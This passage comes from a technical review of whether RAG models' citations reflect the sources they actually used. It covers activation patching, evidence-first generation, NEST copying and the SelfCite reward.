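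The model can write "Kampala" in both cases. What changes is the next token, which is an opening bracket if the model is about to cite and a full stop if it isn't. Van Dort and Heuss traced this difference by activation patching, which moves internal vectors (activations) from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model with the relevant document and save its activations.
2. Run it with the irrelevant document and save those too.
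3. Repeat the second run, but at one chosen place in the network, overwrite the activation with the one from the first run.
4. Check how far the model's preference has shifted from the full stop toward the bracket.

They also did the reverse, putting activations from the irrelevant run into the relevant one to see what would stop the model from citing. The preference is the difference between the two tokens' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Their score compares this difference, Δ, across the runs:

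$$\text{Score} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{irrelevant}}}{\Delta_{\text{relevant}} - \Delta_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

Suppose Δ is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If replacing one activation in the irrelevant run raises Δ to 1, the score is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.5, so the replacement has restored half the difference. A score of 0 means the replacement didn't change Δ, and a score of 1 means the model favors the bracket as strongly as it did with the relevant document.

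Patching has an advantage over deleting a passage because it changes one internal signal and leaves the question and the rest of the prompt in place. It also gives strong evidence that the signal affects the output. But the result depends on which two runs the experimenters compare, since only components that behave differently in the two runs can show an effect.

### Matching names

The strongest early signal involved the name "Uganda". The first layer processes the name where it appears in the document, and later layers pass information about it to the same name in the question. Although the question is worded identically in both runs, replacing the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt citing. That activation seems to encode that the document also mentions Uganda.

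Many attention heads in the middle layers also contributed. Replacing the activations of one of them, head 8 in layer 15, with those from the irrelevant run removed more than 60% of the citing behavior. No head could produce citing alone, and restoring a single helpful one typically recovered only 10–30% of the behavior. Van Dort and Heuss compare the mechanism to a set of conditions that must all hold, so breaking one does a lot of damage but satisfying only one achieves little.

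They conclude that citing relies on shallow cues, mainly matching names. The experiment supports the claim that the model matches names, but doesn't show that it does little else. The relevant document mentioned Uganda and the irrelevant one didn't, so a matching name was a nearly perfect guide to whether the model should cite, and any sensible way of judging relevance would include it. To show that the model does little else, they would need a third kind of document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. If the model cited a sentence about Uganda's lakes as its source for "Kampala", it would be relying on the name alone.

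Van Dort and Heuss also found that the model's representation of "Kampala", at the moment it wrote the word, was not among the most decisive drivers of its decision whether to cite. This finding is more directly relevant to faithfulness. If the model cited because it had taken "Kampala" from the document, one might expect that representation to be important to the decision, as they did. They suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs alongside the one producing the answer.

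I would treat this as a hint. The same paper describes a cluster of effects at the final answer tokens, where signals from earlier layers come together, so the answer's position is relevant. Information that the answer came from the document might also reach the citation by another path. Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they didn't trace how the model produced the answer, which they would need to do to tell whether the two processes overlap.

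Their interventions make the separation more convincing. When the model had failed to cite a relevant document, they multiplied the output of the components that promote citing by 1.2. This produced more than 90% of the missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Scaling down a set of necessary components removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents, with a small loss of accuracy. If a citation can be added without changing the answer, its presence is weak evidence of how the model reached that answer.

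Across all questions, turning these components up produced more correct citations and slightly more spurious ones, and turning them down reduced both. They seem to act partly as a general control on how readily the model cites.

All of these results come from one model with 8 billion weights. The prompts contained a single document, so the model only had to choose whether to cite it, but a user of a RAG system usually wants to know why it cited one passage and not another. Van Dort and Heuss tested the same components, without further tuning, on 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require several documents. The model cited exactly the right documents for 0.1% of the questions before they amplified the components and 2.4% after, so nearly every answer still had missing or wrong citations. Some of the failures were formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of the bracketed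 number the scoring required.

The share of correct answers on HotpotQA also rose, from 55% to 64%. This suggests that the components do more than control citing, and that citing and answering are less separate than they seemed on the simpler questions.

### Evidence from larger models

Command R+, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published either kind of experiment on a newer or larger model. *ProvenAI* reports one case where a perfect citation audit did not match the effects of removing documents, but it used a smaller model than any of these.

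The nearest test on larger models concerns legal reasoning. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave seven open models with 8 to 70 billion weights the facts of a case, and asked each for a verdict under a named legal authority and the name of the authority it relied on. They then changed the authority but kept the facts. For example, they asked whether the same events violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and separately whether they violated Article 3, which prohibits torture.

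The models named the correct authority in 67–100% of their answers. Changing the authority changed the verdict in 30–77% of cases on the human rights questions and on a set of US Supreme Court opinions, and in 43–50% on questions about confidentiality agreements. The gap between naming an authority and depending on it persisted in larger models. On the Article 8 and Article 3 questions, Qwen3-14B changed its verdict 31.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

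Part of that gap is harmless. Sadhu and colleagues point out that the same facts can violate both articles or neither, so a model that gives the same verdict twice may be right both times. A changed verdict also doesn't always show that the model took the authority into account, because rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 14–23% of verdicts in the five models they checked. Each comparison used only about 30 cases per model.

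The lowest figures, 0–22%, come from a task in which the model reads part of a court decision and chooses the holding (the legal rule) that completes it. The researchers replaced the cited precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text unchanged. I don't find a low rate worrying here, because the text still indicates what the precedent held, and a careful lawyer would usually choose the same holding whatever the case was called.

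In these tests, the authority was part of the question or the case text, and the models didn't have to choose among retrieved passages. The results therefore only suggest that a larger model's citations might have the same weakness. Checking this directly wouldn't be expensive, since Khan and Bhuyan did all their work on free graphics processors. A planting test also needs only the model's written answers, so researchers could run it on commercial models whose weights they can't inspect.

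## Designs that tie the answer to the cited passage

In the planting tests, adding a few words changed a model's citation but not its answer. Developers can try to prevent this by building systems that tie the citation more closely to the answer. How well this works depends largely on whether the system chooses the citation before, while, or after it writes the answer.

### Citations added after the answer

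*MPR-CiteG* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that came second in a competition on answering scientific questions. The system gives a language model the ten best documents and prompts it for an answer, which has no citations yet. Software then splits the answer into sentences, and the system prompts the same model to identify the document that is the direct origin of each sentence. This second prompt also includes an instruction not to be too strict, and to cite a document if the information plausibly comes from it.

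The second prompt can't show where a sentence came from, because it contains only the sentence and the documents. It would work the same way if a person had written the answer. One of the paper's example answers describes a single study on detecting diabetes, but the system cites different papers for the study's two accuracy figures, 95.7% and 95.1%. Readers can check each figure against the paper cited for it, but the citations don't show whether the model took the figure from that paper.

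Lee and colleagues treat a citation as a sign that the model based the sentence on the cited document. Their test measures how similar each sentence with a citation is to the cited document's title and abstract, which is at best a rough indication of whether the document supports the sentence. The system took about 52 seconds per question, including the search, on one graphics card.

Similar methods can repair citations that a model has already written. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) compare those citations with the retrieved articles, using keywords, similarity of meaning or a small language model. They report a relative improvement of 15.46% in their product's overall accuracy metrics, with little added time or cost. They suggest that a company could then switch to a model about twelve times cheaper without losing performance.

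But this kind of correction can make citations less informative about which passages influenced the answer. Suppose a model answered "Berlin" mainly because of the passage saying that Bonn is no longer the capital, and cited that passage. A corrector would probably replace that citation with one to the Berlin article. Readers would get better support for the answer but lose the only pointer to the passage the model had used.

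These citations are added after the answer is finished, and they provide no new evidence about what the answer depends on. ContextCite also starts from a finished answer, but it gets such evidence by rerunning the model on altered text.

A model prompted to write its own citations usually puts each one right after the statement it is meant to support. The citation is still a self-report of which source the model used, and nothing in the design makes it accurate.

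### Choosing the evidence first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reverse the order:

1. The model copies out short spans from the documents that help to answer the question.
2. It sorts the spans into groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
3. It writes one sentence per group, with instructions to cover everything in the group's spans and nothing else. It can also see the sentences it has already written.

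Each group of spans then becomes the citation for its sentence. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what color the Oscars carpet was and why it wasn't red. The selected spans say that the carpet will be "champagne" and that the change suits an event that runs from daytime into evening. The model combines them into one sentence.

The argument for selecting spans before writing is that if the writing step receives only those spans, the retrieved documents can affect the wording only through them. The system cites the same spans, so readers don't have to trust the model's account of its sources. Duplicates also cause less trouble. If two passages name Berlin as the capital and the model selects one, the writing step can't use the other.

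The published system doesn't fully meet this condition. In the prompted version, the writing step receives the documents with the selected spans marked, so the model can also read the surrounding text, and evidently does. Human annotators found that 109 of its sentences lacked full support. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as a selected span or in an adjacent one.

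Removing the surrounding text would fix this leak, but short spans can be hard to understand alone. Rainey, Acar and Sezer (2026) point out in *SPIRE* that a table cell means nothing without its row and column headings. Their retrieval method attaches titles and headings to each excerpt and records its exact place in the document. They report better citations than with ordinary passages under the same length limit. An evidence-first system could give the writing step only excerpts like these and show readers the same text.

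Even then, the model could answer from its parametric memory. Given a span that says Berlin is the capital of Germany, it could state that fact from its weights and barely use the span. Choosing evidence first can prevent uncited passages from directly influencing the answer while the model writes it, but can't guarantee that the cited passage influences it.

The selection step is a more serious weakness because the model still has every passage in its input then. The prompt calls for the smallest number of spans that answer the question, which encourages the model to settle on an answer first. In the earlier example of mixed evidence about a treatment, a model whose weights make "yes" more likely could select the one passage that agrees and answer from it. The citation would support the answer, and removing the span from the writing step might well change the answer. But the model would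 have chosen the answer during selection, for reasons the citation doesn't show.

Researchers could first ask each question without documents, then check whether the model tends to select passages that agree with its remembered answer. They could also edit the documents before the model selects passages, to see whether its choice of evidence depends on their content.

Slobodkin and colleagues measured whether the cited passages support the answer, not whether they influenced it. Their baseline was a standard prompt in which the model cites whole documents as it writes, and they compared it with a version of their method that plans and writes in a single run. Human annotators provided the figures for support, checking time and helpfulness.

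| | Citing while writing | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: sentences fully supported | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Questions: time to check support | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Questions: helpfulness, out of 5 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Questions: time to produce an answer | 6.7 seconds | 9.6 seconds |
| Summaries: sentences fully supported | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Summaries: time to check support | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |
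| Summaries: time to produce a summary | 9.2 seconds | 50.2 seconds |

Checking is faster because the citations are much shorter. The shorter citations also partly explain the lower support for summaries, since a whole document is more likely than a few short spans to contain every detail of a sentence. The test sets were small, with 45 questions and 65 summaries, and annotators agreed only moderately about support.

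The paper also tries adding citations after the answer. In question answering, an automatic judge found support for 50.2% of sentences with this method, compared with 89.3% when the evidence came first. The judge may exaggerate the gap, because it scored citations to whole documents at only 49.8%, while people scored them at 87.6%.

### Copying words from the source

A system can also copy the source's words into its answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, extended kNN-LM to do this and called the system NEST. It first retrieves 40 passages and builds a small datastore from them, so it doesn't have to index every token in the collection. It then blends the neighbors' probabilities with the base model's, as kNN-LM does, but gives the neighbors more weight when the nearest one is much closer than the farthest.

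If the neighbors have enough weight, NEST copies the chosen token together with the words that follow it in the source. It then checks the added tokens in order and cuts the span at the first one it rejects. The probability of keeping a token w is

$$P(\text{keep } w) = \min\left(1,\; \frac{p(w)}{\gamma \cdot \max_{v} p(v)}\right)$$

Here p is the blended probability given the text so far, the maximum is over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and γ sets how lenient the check is. The main experiments used a γ of 0.05. If the copied token has a probability of 0.02 and the most probable token has 0.50, NEST keeps the copied token with a probability of 0.02/(0.05 × 0.50), or 80%, even though it is 25 times less probable.

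When NEST copies a word other than the most probable token, copying has clearly changed the text, because the system would otherwise have picked that token. But if the copied word was already the most probable, the model might have written it anyway. NEST records exactly which words it copied and from where, but not which of them it would have written without the source.

The source of a span's first token is also less certain than the source of the rest. Several neighbors may share that token and all add to its probability, but NEST continues the span from the closest one and cites only that source.

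NEST copied between 33.2% and 95.5% of its tokens, depending on the model and task. With Llama-2-Chat 70B, the largest model tested, it copied 58.8% of its tokens on NaturalQuestions, in spans of 4.3 tokens on average. A cited document can contain a span that short without supporting the sentence around it, much as a sentence about Mahler's operas helped kNN-LM predict "Carmen" in a sentence about a singer.

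The table shows answer quality with the 70B model. The NaturalQuestions figures are the percentage of responses that contain a correct answer, and the biography figures are a factual accuracy score that penalizes very short texts.

| System | NaturalQuestions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.1 | 34.2 |
| kNN-LM | 51.2 | 36.1 |
| NEST | 51.6 | 41.6 |
| Passages in the prompt | 55.4 | 52.9 |
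| Passages in the prompt, plus NEST | 55.2 | 59.2 |

NEST ran 1.8 times as fast as the base model because it can check several copied tokens at once, but it is less accurate than putting the passages in the prompt. Combining the two methods recovers the accuracy, but the passages can then also influence the words that NEST doesn't copy, and the record of copying doesn't show that influence. On NaturalQuestions, the combined system copied only 44.9% of its tokens.

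Li and colleagues call NEST's references accurate because the text comes directly from the source. The references do correctly identify where the words came from. But the main results cover only how much text NEST copied and how good its answers were, not whether the sources supported whole sentences or what NEST would have answered without them.

### Rewarding citations by their removal effect

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, keep the usual order of statement and then citation, but train the model to choose citations whose removal matters. For a statement r and retrieved text C, they score a set of cited sentences E by adding two quantities. The "drop" is how far the statement's log-probability falls when they remove E. The "hold" is how its log-probability changes when they keep only E, so it is near zero if the citation is enough by itself. The term for the full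 text cancels, which leaves

$$\text{Reward}(E) = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The earlier example with two duplicate passages shows how this works. The probability of "Berlin" was 0.98 with both passages, 0.97 with either one and 0.60 with neither. Suppose the prompt also contains an irrelevant passage that has no effect on the answer. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

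| Cited | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the duplicates | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Both duplicates | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| The irrelevant passage | 0 | −0.49 | −0.49 |

Citing both duplicate passages scores best, so the reward avoids the usual weakness of removing one passage at a time. However, it encourages longer citations, even when one passage would be enough for a reader.

The reward changes little with citation when the fact is well known. If the model gave "Berlin" a probability of 0.97 without any passages, citing both passages would earn only about 0.01, and citing nothing would earn about −0.01. The reward would still slightly favor a citation, although Wallat and colleagues advise against citing a passage for a remembered answer.

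Chuang and colleagues sampled ten possible citations from LongCite-8B for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward, leaving the statement unchanged. In a summary of a government report, the chosen citation included a relevant sentence that the original had missed and left out an irrelevant one. Its reward was only slightly higher, at 0.578 compared with 0.547. They then used 2,000 examples to train the model to prefer the improved citations over its original ones.

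On LongBench-Cite, picking the best of ten candidates raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training alone raised it to 77.9, and combining the two gave 79.1. But the training reward measures the cited text's influence on the answer, while GPT-4o judged the citations by whether they supported the statements. The improvement therefore shows that the effects of removing text help identify supporting sentences, but not how much more often the trained model cites what it used. Citations from a single attention head of LongCite-8B scored even higher on this benchmark, at 86.4, and that head was chosen without removing text.

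A planting test would be a more independent check. Search agents rewarded only for correct answers did no better on it than their base model, and it would be useful to know whether rewarding the citations themselves makes a difference.

When a rejected citation was shorter than the preferred one, the researchers normally added random nearby sentences to it so that the model wouldn't simply learn to prefer longer citations. Without this step, the trained model cited too much, which lowered its F1 on HotpotQA to 60.5, below the untrained model's 64.1.

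Scoring the candidates takes roughly ten extra model runs per statement, since about five distinct citations remain after duplicates are removed and each needs two runs. The trained model can skip this step, and its answers were about as accurate as before (69.8, compared with 69.6). Accuracy fell from 71.7 to 64.6 in a version that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learned to cite from ContextCite's output. Chuang and colleagues think it fell because they hadn't mixed general instruction data into that first stage of training.
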